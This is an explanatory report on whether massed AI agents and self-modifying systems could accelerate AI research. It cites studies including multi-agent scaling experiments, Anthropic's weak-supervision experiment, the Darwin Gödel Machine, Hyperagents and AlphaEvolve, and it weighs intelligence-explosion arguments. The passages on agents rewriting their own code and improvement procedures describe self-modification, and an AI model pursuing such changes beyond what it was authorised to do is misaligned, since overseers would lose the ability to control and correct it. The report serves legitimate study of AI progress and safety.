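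Copying also does little if the model is a weak researcher. The research equation measures all effort in a single unit, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli objects that this would make some number of first-year computer science students better at AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. A million copies of a model that cannot recognize a promising research direction may never find one. Copying would be much more valuable once a model was as good as the best researchers.

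### The slow corporations argument

Nobody has seen a company with hundreds of thousands of excellent AI researchers. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* tries to estimate what such a company could do by first considering how badly a company would do with far less labor than companies have today. The essay describes three imaginary companies with the same total computing power, measured in years of running one Nvidia H100 chip.

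| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Median at a leading AI company | Similar to a leading AI company that has hired quickly | The world's best 100 |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing power, in H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

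A thought experiment compares three AI companies. NormalCorp is a future AI company with human staff. SlowCorp has a fiftieth of NormalCorp's time and a fifth of its people, none of them better than NormalCorp's median researcher. AutomatedCorp has 200,000 AI researchers, each working 50 times as fast as a person. The author guesses that NormalCorp would need a tenth of its year or less to match all of SlowCorp's progress. The improvement in labor from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is at least as big as that from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, so it should speed up progress at least tenfold. The author's best guess is about twentyfold.

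Chan and colleagues briefly make the same argument. They suggest that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers as today, or if today's researchers worked at a tenth of the speed. Anyone who agrees but thinks that far more labor would barely help has to explain why the present amount happens to be just about enough.

One possible explanation is that the duplication penalty gets heavier as a company grows. The author allows for this by making AutomatedCorp's staff 50 times as large as NormalCorp's, but SlowCorp's a fifth the size. The two changes have about the same effect if λ is 0.7 for SlowCorp and 0.3 for AutomatedCorp, since 5^0.7 is about 3.1 and 50^0.3 is about 3.2. Another possible explanation is that people need time to start a task, so a week is worth less than a fiftieth of a year. The author accepts that this makes SlowCorp look somewhat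 worse than it should.

A company might also have chosen its current mix of labor and computing power because the two are in balance. A farmer given a hundred times the usual water would not grow much more wheat, even though a hundredth of the usual amount would greatly shrink the crop. The author doubts that AI research is so balanced, because its computing power has grown more than ten-million-fold since AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, and research has stayed productive throughout.

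In a further objection, one reader of the essay calculated that SlowCorp has 625,000 chips per researcher and cannot finish an ordinary training run, which takes longer than a week. The reader argued that SlowCorp would fail if it suddenly had to work this way, because everyone's methods are designed for a different mix of labor and chips. A fairer comparison would be a world where AI research had always had these constraints and people had developed faster training runs and automated more of their experiments. The reader thought progress would still be slower there but could not guess by how much. The objection is serious because the argument depends on a confident guess about SlowCorp.

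Another reader thought a tenfold speedup more likely than a twentyfold one, because a thousand research groups might find the same 20 insights 50 times. The author replied that AutomatedCorp's researchers are also faster and more capable. With λ at 0.4, having 50 times as many workers is equivalent to working about five times as fast, much less than the fiftyfold speed increase the company also gets. A third reader suggested that AI labor mostly allows more thinking between experiments, with returns that may diminish steeply.

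The thought experiment makes it hard to believe that more and faster researchers would add almost nothing, but it cannot establish a tenfold or twentyfold speedup because both figures are guesses. The author and readers disagreed most over the objection about experiments.

### Computing power for experiments

A researcher with an idea for training a better model usually has to test it by training a model, which takes compute. Copying the researcher adds no compute, and the copies may leave less for experiments if they run on the same chips. If every idea needs a large test, having a thousand times as many researchers will mostly increase the number of ideas waiting to be tested.

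More thinking can replace some experiments. Researchers can design tests more carefully, drop bad ideas earlier or try an idea on a small model and extrapolate. Chan and colleagues say the evidence on how far this can go is mixed. Researchers already make some accurate predictions from very small models, but small experiments may reveal little about what works in the largest ones. One reader of the slow corporations essay doubted that anyone could have developed tool use or reasoning models by experimenting on networks as small as GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, because models that small might not be capable enough to show whether the method works.

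The essay answers that a company could aim for a smaller final model. If it trained that model with a thousandth of the computing power, it could run many experiments close to full size. The essay estimates that this would sacrifice a little over four years of algorithmic progress. Better software would also reduce the computing power needed for experiments of a fixed size. The essay supposes that AutomatedCorp could train a model comparable to GPT-4 in a week on 100 chips. But if researchers have to test ideas near the size of the latest model, and use each gain in efficiency to make that model more capable, the number of experiments they can run stays the same.

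Economists measure how well one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If labor becomes 1% more expensive relative to computing power, a cost-minimizing company will use σ percent more computing power per worker. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough of one can make up for a fixed supply of the other. When it is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer one eventually limits output. At zero, extra labor is useless without more computing power.

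A standard formula uses σ to predict research effort: R = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where L is labor, K is experiment compute, γ is the weight on compute, and ρ = 1 − 1/σ. The table shows how R changes when compute stays fixed and the weights are equal.

| Elasticity σ | Research effort with 100 times the labor | With unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 time | 1 time |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
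| 0.83 | 6 times | 32 times |
| 1 | 10 times | No limit |
| 2.58 | 35 times | No limit |

The third row corresponds to a case in Tom Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, which finds that unlimited superintelligent labor would speed up software progress about thirtyfold. The duplication penalty could reduce all these gains further. With λ at 0.5, the tenfold increase in effort at σ = 1 gives only about 3.2 times the progress.

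Equal weights may also overstate labor's contribution. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues write in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that if a company spends efficiently, the weight on each input at σ = 1 equals that input's share of spending. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up around a third of the cost of training models. With a weight of one third on labor, a hundred times the labor gives 4.6 times the research effort, or about 2.2 times the progress after a duplication penalty of 0.5.

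The same formula can also account for research tasks that AI cannot do at all. Suppose AI can do 90% of the tasks and people move to the remaining tenth. If extra work on one task cannot make up for too little work on another, unlimited copies raise research effort at most tenfold, as under Amdahl's law. Tadepalli assumes an elasticity between tasks of 0.61, which raises the limit to about 370-fold. With the same elasticity, the limit is about sixfold if AI can do only half the tasks. A developer may therefore gain more from teaching its model another research skill than from running more copies of it.

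### Can labor replace experiments?

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ from 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, each covering one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers over this period, so they could examine how far the companies shifted towards it.

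Their first specification treats raw computing power and labor as the two inputs and gives σ = 2.58, which makes them strong substitutes. Their second replaces raw computing power with the number of experiments a company can run near the size of its largest models, and gives σ = −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would make extra researchers useless without more experiments.

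The results conflict because computing power became cheaper while the largest models grew. Calculations became cheaper relative to a researcher's time, and companies spent a larger share of their money on them, as they would if calculations could replace researchers. But an experiment near the largest scale became more expensive relative to a researcher's time. If experiments are the real input, the same shift in spending means that companies paid more for experiments because researchers could not replace them.

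If raw computing power were the right input, adding the size of training runs to the first specification should not have changed its estimate. It did, which counts in favor of the second specification. But the second depends heavily on a rough assumption. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for experiment compute, so they took a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024 and applied this ratio to every company in every year. As a result, the number of large experiments a company could run never changes in their data. Training compute also appears on both sides of the second regression, so its very close fit is weak evidence that the model is right.

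Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for OpenAI in 2024, with 90% of research and development compute going to experiments and 10% to final training runs. The two figures may be based on different definitions of experiments and training. If the ratio were wrong by the same factor every year, neither estimate of σ would be affected, but an error that changed over time could distort both.

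The first result also varies with the method and data used, although Whitfill and Wu describe their checks as giving similar results throughout. When they calculated the price of computing power differently, the estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which would make labor and computing power complements. Using only data from 2020 onwards, they estimated 1.49 with a standard error of 0.67, so the true value could easily be above or below 1. The headcounts included staff who did no research, and many of the wages came from job advertisements and salary websites.

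Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. They would prefer companies to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and computing power and compare the results. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) also proposes randomizing compute budgets. Using AI agents in place of human researchers would make such trials cheaper. A company could spend even less by asking its research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power and with both.

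## What have experiments with many AI agents at once found?

Researchers can measure the effect of adding agents by giving the same task to one AI agent, then to ten, then to a hundred. A larger group might finish sooner, solve more problems in the same time, or solve a problem that one agent never would. The results are easy to misread because ten agents also use about ten times as much computing power as one. If a single agent could do as well with ten times as many tokens, then the only benefit of using a group is that it saves time.

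### Working alone or in teams

In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran up to 100 agents at a time on 12 tasks. These included speeding up code for AI chips, balancing the load inside a neural network, rewriting a mathematical proof so that a computer can check it, and breaking into a web browser. Every agent used Qwen3.8-27B, a model with 27 billion weights, and had a program that scored its attempts. Each had 12 hours, so 100 agents used 1,200 agent-hours.

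The researchers compared agents that worked alone with agents that shared a forum, where they could post and read notes at any time. Adding more solo agents soon brought little further improvement. Depending on the task, the best of 50 achieved between 81% and 100% of the improvement achieved by the best of 100. When the researchers split 100 agents into ten separate teams of ten, the best team's result beat that of the best of 100 solo agents on 10 of the 12 tasks and was 27% higher on average. With only ten agents in total, a team scored 10% higher on average than the best of ten solo agents.

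Simple statistics explain most of this. If scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best of N attempts is μ + σa, where a is the expected largest of N draws from a standard normal distribution. The value of a is about 1.54 for ten attempts, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000, so each tenfold increase adds less than the one before. Cooperation helps by raising μ. On Graph Node Classification, a machine-learning task with a maximum score of 100, one agent averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8, while a team of ten averaged 79.0. If solo scores were normally distributed, about one solo agent in 90 would score that high. The formula correctly predicted whether teams would beat solo agents on 9 of the 12 tasks. It is less reliable when many attempts fail or reach the maximum score.

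On four of the tasks, the researchers also put all the agents in a single team. Scores rose at first as the team grew, but on all four tasks a team of 100 did worse than a team of 64. Ten teams of ten beat one team of 100 by 8% to 30%, and on two tasks the team of 100 did worse than the best of 100 agents who never communicated. The likely cause is copying, which spreads a good idea quickly but can also lead a large team to settle on one approach too early. In one small team, six of eight teammates resubmitted another agent's new best solution within ten minutes.

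The evidence for a peak below 100 agents is thin, though. Wang and colleagues ran each large team size only one to five times. In the teams of 64 and 100, the forum's index listed only the newest and unread posts, so agents may have overlooked older findings. A better forum might move the peak, as Trammell's idea of parallelization technology suggests.

When a manager agent assigned all the work and the other agents could not talk to each other, teams did worse than agents working alone on all three tasks reported. On a task about locating the source of groundwater pollution, the best of ten managed teams scored 68.4, while the average team without a manager scored 76.5. Workers had to wait for the manager and could learn of each other's findings only through it. However, the orchestrating agent in *SwarmResearch* (2026), which changes how many agents work in parallel as the search goes deeper,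 found solutions as good as or better than those of leading alternatives on 13 of 15 open-ended optimization tasks. It also did better than any fixed number of agents.

### Finishing sooner

The philosopher Toby Ord found that four agents needed about twice as many tokens in total as one agent to reach the same performance (quoted in Clark 2026, *Import AI 475*). Each of the four used about half as many tokens as the single agent, so together they could finish in about half the time. This corresponds to a duplication penalty λ of 0.5, because 4^0.5 is 2.

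Ord estimates more generally that having ten times as many agents helps as much as giving one agent three to five times as many tokens, which puts λ between about 0.48 and 0.70. Ord had hoped for a lower λ, because a heavier penalty for working in parallel would make an intelligence explosion less likely.

Using more agents to finish sooner is expensive. If λ is 0.5, finishing in a tenth of the time takes 100 agents, each using a tenth of the tokens that one agent working alone would need, so the total bill is ten times as high. If λ is 0.7, it takes about 27 agents and the bill is 2.7 times as high. A company racing against competitors might be willing to pay either amount to finish sooner.

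The order of the steps also limits how much running many agents at once can speed up research. *Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) simulates research as a network of steps, each of which can start only after the steps it builds on. Chai fitted the simulation to two real automated searches for training recipes, one for a language model and one for an image generator. The simulated language-model search has about 723 steps in 17 layers. In the real search, the best recipe lay 94% of the way down the network.

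A large group of agents could try dozens of variants in one layer at once, but it would still have to go through almost every layer in turn to reach the best recipe. Chai assumes that a step in the deepest layer takes ten times as long as the first step. With these settings, one agent needs roughly 30 times as long to do every step as to follow a single chain to the bottom, so no number of agents could finish the whole search more than about 30 times as fast as one. *SwarmBench* (2026), which tests how well models manage groups of agents, likewise finds that the time saved depends less on how many agents run at once than on whether the managing agent avoids waiting and repeated work.

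Letting one agent run for longer helped little on Graph Node Classification. Wang and colleagues found that extending a session from 6 hours to 12 raised the average score from 52.0 to 52.7. Two agents sharing notes for 6 hours used the same number of agent-hours and gained 5.4 points.

*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) finds a similar pattern across four benchmarks and four agent systems, with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. Past a certain budget, extra tokens help more in separate sessions than in one long session. The paper uses Elo ratings, the chess rating system, in which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. Running ten independent sessions instead of one is worth exactly 400 points, because if eleven attempts are equally promising, the best is ten times as likely to be among the ten as to be the remaining one. A single long session keeps improving, but past that budget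 it gains less than 400 points for each tenfold increase in tokens.

How soon starting a second attempt becomes more useful than continuing the first depends heavily on how the system works. *WybeCoder* (2026) tested GPT-5 on writing programs together with proofs that they are correct. An agent working step by step reached that point after about 22 model calls, while a group of agents that divided the problem into smaller goals reached it only after about 1,200.

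### Covering more problems

A laboratory with a thousand unrelated problems can give each one to a different agent, and the agents will have little reason to duplicate each other's work. Genewein and colleagues credit OpenAI with generating hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in one batch and with finding and drafting patches for nearly a thousand security flaws in Linux, and they expect such feats to become cheap. Neither feat required one enormous insight, and most of the individual results did not depend on the others.

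Eventually another part of the work limits progress. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's Mythos Preview model found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities within weeks, and that people now have more trouble fixing these flaws than finding them.

The need to check results can also limit a group of agents working on a single problem. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) tested ten leading models and found that they often failed to recognize which of their parallel attempts to submit. Wang and colleagues avoided this difficulty by choosing tasks with an automatic scorer. In AI research, the scorer is often a training run, which uses scarce experiment compute.

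### Problems that one agent doesn't solve

The clearest case in Wang and colleagues' data is the formalization of Carleson's theorem, a difficult result in mathematical analysis. Agents had to write a proof that a computer could check, and it was scored out of 100 with partial credit. Agents working alone averaged 3.5, and the best of 100 scored 19.0. Teams of ten agents that shared their progress averaged 23.2, which was higher than the best solo score, and the best of ten teams scored 54.8.

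A better model can achieve much the same thing. On this task, a single agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol beat a team of ten Qwen agents, which cost about as much as one or two GPT-5.6-sol agents. But for the price of five GPT-5.6-sol agents, the researchers could run eight Qwen teams, and the best team scored 52.0, against 47.9 for the best of the five agents. At equal cost, the Qwen teams beat five GPT-5.6-sol agents on four of eight tasks. A group of weak agents can therefore sometimes replace a stronger one, but the advantage of teamwork shrinks as the task gets easier for the model. When the researchers repeated the experiment with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, solo agents soon reached the top score on the tasks that were easy for this model.

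Teams of agents can also do work closer to original research. In *Agentic Swarms Discover Enhanchment of Fractional Chern Insulator Gaps*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked groups of up to 48 Claude Opus 5.5 agents to improve the design of a state of matter in which electrons collectively behave as if they carried a fraction of their normal charge. The agents tried to make the state's energy gap as large as possible, because a larger gap makes the state more robust.

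The best groups of agents started from two known designs and enlarged the gap by factors of 10.8 and 16.3. Six agents working alone enlarged it by factors of 1.1 to 3.2 on the first design. On the second, three of six found no valid improvement, and the others reached factors of 3.6, 7.5 and 11.5.

Zhang and colleagues traced how a group of 18 agents did this. One agent found a small improvement, another raised it to 2.4 times the original gap, and a third combined ideas from six agents and eventually reached 10.6 times. The large gains required changing two kinds of settings together, which the group did in 45% of the designs it tested and isolated agents did in fewer than 1%. The group also tried 38 search strategies in its first two hours, compared with 6 for two isolated agents. That is fewer per agent, so the group's breadth came from its size, and its advantage more likely came from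 combining partial results.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a larger budget doesn't explain the group's advantage, because each member used fewer tokens than an isolated agent. But each used only somewhat fewer, so the 18 agents together used far more than one isolated agent. A fairer test would give one agent the whole group's budget, or compare the group with the best of 18 isolated agents.

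Agents must communicate when each has information that the others lack, because isolated agents can't combine their facts, however many agents there are. *s³* (2026), which trains agents in groups of four and tests them in groups of up to sixteen, separates this case from ordinary searching. When any agent could find the answer alone, communication is useful only if it does better than adding more searchers.

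*Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026) compared 180 combinations of models, tasks and ways of organizing agents. Groups did much better than single agents on work that can be divided and worse on work that has to happen in order. A statistical model could pick the best arrangement for a new task 87% of the time from the task's features. The 2025 research paper behind this summary, which has the same title, also warns about relying on easy benchmarks. Five agents voting on short programming exercises can correct each other's errors, but the advantage groups have when a task needs only a single answer often reverses when agents must act over many steps, as most AI research requires.

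### Anthropic's experiment on weak supervision

In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which agents did AI research themselves. The question was whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one, which matters because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. The weak supervisor's own performance set the floor for the score, and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers set the ceiling. The fraction of the gap that a method recovers is

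(score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

A method scores 0% if the strong model does no better than its supervisor, and 100% if the method works as well as training on correct answers.

Two human researchers recovered about 23% in roughly a week. Several Claude agents then worked in parallel, proposing hypotheses, testing them and sharing their findings, and recovered 97%. Their 800 total hours of work cost about $18,000 in computing, or $22.50 an hour. If the two people worked ordinary 40-hour weeks, the agents had about ten times as many hours. The agents may not have been better researchers per hour, but a laboratory can buy another 800 hours of their work much more easily than it can hire more people.

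According to Anthropic, the method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. A large group may make such failures more likely, because the more methods the agents try, the more likely it is that the best-scoring one fits quirks of the small test. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, so the agents did not have to do the part of research at which Anthropic thinks its models are still weakest.

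The experiment compared agents with people, so it cannot show how much the agents gained from working in parallel. One agent working for 800 hours might also have recovered 97%, or it might have stopped improving after 50 hours.

### The 10,000 agents behind a Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow can break down, with some quantity growing to infinity in a finite time. In 2026, OpenAI's AI proved that this can happen when an outside force acts on the fluid. Davenport (2026) reports in *It's the Agents, Stupid!* that OpenAI used about 10,000 agents. According to the VentureBeat report that Davenport links to, OpenAI could not rule out having benefited from a researcher's private data in Codex, its coding tool.

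The proof shows that a system with thousands of agents can solve a famous problem, but not that the problem needed thousands. To test that, OpenAI would have to give the same problem to groups of 10, 100 and 1,000 agents, using the same model and starting material, and see which groups succeeded. If a group of 100 had found the proof in a few weeks, the other 9,900 agents would only have made the work faster. If most of the 10,000 pursued dead ends and one small team found the key idea, the large number would have helped by raising the chance that some team would find it. The private data would complicate even this comparison, because it might have given any group that had it a head start.

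Such cases also become publicly known because they succeeded. One would need to know how many similar groups failed to estimate what 10,000 agents usually achieve.

### Naam's case against very large groups

In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam doubts that huge groups of agents would lead to superintelligence. Naam accepts that more agents can solve many problems faster, but argues that they do much less to help a system solve harder problems, where the gains shrink very quickly and may stop altogether. Naam therefore finds it hard to see how even billions of copies of today's models could keep making breakthroughs.

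Naam supports this by comparing curves from experiments with those assumed in studies that predict an intelligence explosion, first up to 100 agents and then up to a billion. To put them on one scale, Naam measures each curve in units of its own gain from one agent to ten. With a billion agents, the gain is about four units by the formula for independent attempts, but more than 14,000 if research output grows with the square root of the number of agents.

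The controlled experiments support the first part of the argument. Adding agents who work alone improves the best score, but the gains shrink quickly, and Wang and colleagues' largest teams did worse than somewhat smaller ones. The extrapolation to a billion agents is much weaker, since Wang and colleagues tested no more than 100. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) fits a law for effective team size, but it covers only 2 to 30 agents. Its main data come from a model with 7 billion weights, and it tests a leading model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, only on its own.

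The flattening can also come from the formula that researchers fit to their results. *AIRA_2* (2026) ran AI research agents built on Gemini 3.0 in groups of 1, 2, 4 and 8 for up to 72 hours and measured their percentile rank. The fitted curve has to approach 100 as the number of agents grows, because no group can rank above the 100th percentile. The curve may predict the result for 16 agents quite well, but we can't tell from its flat end whether a million agents would discover something new. The same problem arises with any score that has a maximum. Both of the 50-agent teams that Wang and colleagues tried on Graph Node Classification reached the top score, so a larger team could not have scored higher.

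A more basic limitation is that a score doesn't measure research effort. Suppose each tenfold increase in effort raises a score by the same number of points. The curve will look flat at large numbers of agents even if every agent contributes fully, because each point takes more effort to earn than the last. A single agent with a billion times as many tokens would show the same flattening. The research equation accounts for this separately, through the idea difficulty β. Comparing a curve of scores with the equation's N^λ therefore mistakes the difficulty of the problem for a loss of efficiency from adding agents.

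Ord avoids the problem by estimating how many tokens one agent would need to match the group. The table shows how different the same numbers of agents can look. Its last column extends Ord's estimate to groups far larger than any tested in the controlled studies here.

| Agents | Expected best of independent attempts, in standard deviations above the average | Equivalent increase in one agent's tokens, at Ord's rate |
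|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 time |
| 10 | 1.5 | 3 to 5 times |
| 100 | 2.5 | 9 to 25 times |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 81 to 625 times |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 730 to 15,600 times |

Neither column is a safe forecast for a million agents. Independent attempts don't include what agents could learn from each other, and Ord's rate doesn't account for the possibility that agents in a large team hinder each other, as seems to have happened in Wang and colleagues' teams of 100. The conversion into tokens also fails if a single agent stops improving, because no number of extra tokens would then let it match the group. Naam acknowledges that experimental data is more limited than one would want and that better ways of dividing problems could change the conclusion.

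### The experiment that Trammell proposes

Trammell suggests that the proposed test of increasingly large groups of agents use the task of making NanoGPT, a small program for training language models, more efficient within a fixed period. Every group would start with the same easy improvements still available. The design has to distinguish the inefficiency of working in parallel from the growing difficulty of the problem, because a simple curve of scores mixes the two effects.

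The experimenters could also give single agents as many tokens as each group used, which would make the results comparable with Ord's. The arrangements should include several separate teams of ten, since one large team may use the agents poorly. Testing the winning methods on a larger model would show whether they fail to carry over, as the weak-supervision result did.

Trammell would then repeat the test with better tools for coordinating the agents. If adding agents stopped helping at 64 with today's forum and at 640 with an improved one, the experimenters would have a first measurement of how quickly the limit on the number of useful researchers can rise.

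## How can an AI system modify itself, and what has this achieved?

Running more agents does not make each one more capable. Improving every copy at once requires changing what they share, and AI systems can now do some of that work.

### What can change

Five parts of today's systems are open to change. They differ mainly in how soon a change has any effect.

| What changes | Example | When the change takes effect |
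|---|---|---|
| The scaffold | A better tool for editing files | When the agent restarts |
| Training and serving code | A faster way to multiply matrices | At once for running models, in the next training run for new ones |
| Training data | Solutions that a model found and a program checked | After more training |
| The weights | Further training of the existing network | When that training ends |
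| The design of a successor | A new network architecture | After a full training run |

An agent that rewrites its scaffold and restarts has changed itself in the ordinary sense, with the same weights and better tools. An agent that trains its own weights further has also changed itself, though the result may behave quite differently. If an agent designs a new network and trains it from scratch, it has built another system, which inherits none of its weights. Writing faster training code does not improve the agent that wrote it, but makes the next model cheaper to train.

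Genewein and colleagues use the "self" in recursive self-improvement to mean only that the process feeds back into itself, regardless of which system improves. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, thinks the boundaries of the "self" matter more, because a model cannot produce equally good feedback about every layer of its own design. The pace of research also depends on which layer is changed. An agent can edit its scaffold in minutes, while a new network may need months of training on chips that people have to set aside for it.

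### Choosing changes by proof

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that changes itself only after proving that the change will help. The machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a second program that searches for proofs. The searcher works through possible rewrites, looking for a proof that making a particular rewrite now leads to higher utility than leaving the code alone. When it finds one, the machine makes the rewrite, which may replace any part of the code, including the proof searcher. Utility is typically the expected sum of all future rewards:

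u = E[r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T)]

Here t is the present step, T is the machine's last step, and r is the reward at each step. If the machine leaves its code alone, it could still find a better rewrite later, so the proof has to show that switching now is better than waiting. This stops the machine from accepting a small improvement that would rule out a larger one.

The proofs need axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's starting code, how its surroundings respond to its actions, and the utility function, which counts the cost of computing. Even with perfect axioms and unlimited computing power, the machine would miss some improvements. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent formal system of this kind that includes ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and some of those may be about useful rewrites. A real machine would also miss improvements whose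 proofs took too long to find. Schmidhuber wasn't worried about the unprovable improvements, because he thought humans could not do much either if no proof existed. But engineers often adopt a change without proof because they tried it and it worked.

In practice the axioms are the bigger difficulty. For an agent that repairs other people's software, they would have to describe the faults people will report and how a network with billions of weights will respond to each one. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a new testing tool, which may suit a programming agent in one setup but confuse it in another, even though adding the tool sounds like an obvious improvement.

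Proof is still useful for narrower claims. An agent may be able to prove that rewritten code gives the same results as the old code, then time both versions to see which is faster. Genewein and colleagues suggest that verified programs could let agents repair their own critical parts safely.

### Choosing changes by trial

The alternative is trial and error. Shulman proposes testing changes on many copies of an upload and keeping the best. Sotala extends this to any digital mind and adds that the tests could run long enough to reveal delayed problems.

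An AI system can test changes on copies of itself, so a failed experiment wastes only the work of making and testing the copy. A failed experiment on a person's only brain could ruin the person. Nobody has to understand why a change works in order to find it by testing. If one change in a hundred helps, testing 300 changes gives a 95% chance of finding at least one that does. With enough hardware, all 300 tests can run at the same time, and every later copy can start from the improved version.

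The tests have to be good enough to show which copy is best. *Position* (2026), a paper on agentic evolution, describes an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote updates, such as new tools, for agents running on two other models. The researchers removed one stage of the process at a time. Removing the check before an update became permanent did the most damage, because the system then kept broken tools that interfered with the agents' existing abilities.

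### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues applied trial and selection to the scaffold. Their Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one programming agent, which consists of a language model, a tool for running commands and a tool for viewing and editing files. The model's weights never change. Each round, in the version that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, has six steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents. It favors agents with high scores and few working offspring, but any agent in the archive can be chosen.
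2. A model reads the logs of the parent's test results and proposes one new feature.
3. The parent adds this feature to a copy of its own code, which becomes a new agent.
4. The new agent tries ten programming tasks. If it doesn't run or can no longer edit code, the system discards it.
5. If it passes, it tries 50 more tasks. The strongest agents try a further 140.
6. The new agent joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

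The tasks came from SWE-bench, a collection of real problems in open-source Python software. The first agent solved 20% of them. After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50%. A separate run on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%.

The evolved agents had improvements that a human engineer might also have made. They could view a few lines of a file instead of all of it, and replace one piece of text without rewriting the rest. They also made several attempts at a task and had a model choose the best, which probably made each task more expensive to run.

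When the researchers had the original agent write every modification, progress soon tapered off. This suggests that the improved agents had also become better at improving agents. The system also did worse when it kept only the latest version instead of an archive, because one bad change made later progress harder. Two of the best agent's ancestors had scored lower than their own parents, so a system that kept only improvements would have lost that lineage.

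The evolved scaffold also helped other models. Compared with the original scaffold, it raised the share of SWE-bench tasks solved from 19.0% to 59.5% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and from 23.0% to 33.0% with OpenAI's o3-mini.

Small tests can exaggerate such gains. The best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 Polyglot tasks used in the search but 30.7% on the full benchmark. A score on 50 tasks has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, and picking the highest of dozens of scores favors agents that were lucky.

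The researchers had deliberately made the first agent simple, and the best agent still did worse than the leading closed systems of the time. Models have since improved far more than this scaffold did. According to Anthropic, models' scores on SWE-bench rose from the low single digits to nearly the maximum in two years.

### Changing the part that makes the changes

The Darwin Gödel Machine could not edit the procedure that proposed new features. It also relied on self-modification being much the same skill as programming. An agent that became better at writing poetry, for example, would not necessarily become better at editing its own code.

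*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addressed both problems by putting the part that does tasks and the part that makes modifications into one program, all of which the agent can edit. The new system improved about as much as the old one on Polyglot, and did significantly better at reviewing research papers and designing rewards for training robots. Among other changes, it gave itself a lasting memory and a way to track its performance.

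The researchers then moved evolved agents to a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The agents were still good at producing improved graders, and nearly all the benefit came from the part that makes modifications. This is better evidence that the agents had become better at making improvements than a higher programming score would be. But the model's weights and the tests stayed fixed, and so did the rule for choosing parent agents in the main experiments. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues write that their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

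The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes other successors. The Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by the performance of whole clades, each consisting of an agent and all its descendants. Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its own tools while working on a task.

### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses trial and selection to improve algorithms, including some that Google uses to train and run AI models. A person first supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes an evaluation function that scores each version of the program (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). The system then shows a language model an earlier version from its database, along with some others as inspiration, and the model proposes an edit. The system applies the edit, runs and scores the new program, and stores the result.

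The original system used two models. Gemini 2.0 Flash produced many suggestions quickly, and the more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally added better ones. Users can order tests from easiest to hardest so that the system discards bad versions early.

The scores matter mainly because they determine which programs the model sees. In experiments with the same kind of loop, *DeltaEvolve* (2026) found that hiding the scores from the model made little difference, but performance collapsed when the model was shown randomly chosen earlier programs, even with the scores visible.

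One of AlphaEvolve's targets was a kernel, a small program that does one kind of calculation on an AI chip. This kernel multiplies large matrices during Gemini's training by splitting them into blocks, and the best block size depends on the matrices and the chip. DeepMind collected matrix sizes from real use, had AlphaEvolve optimize for half of them and tested the result on the other half. AlphaEvolve could change only how the blocks were chosen, so its edits could not make the multiplication incorrect.

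The new method made the kernel 23% faster on average than the experts' method had, and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. If "23% faster" means that the kernel does 23% more work in the same time, it must have accounted for about 5% of training time, so even an infinitely fast kernel would have saved only about 5%.

Engineering time fell by a much larger proportion. Novikov and colleagues write that the work took days instead of several months, although Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), gives the earlier time as weeks.

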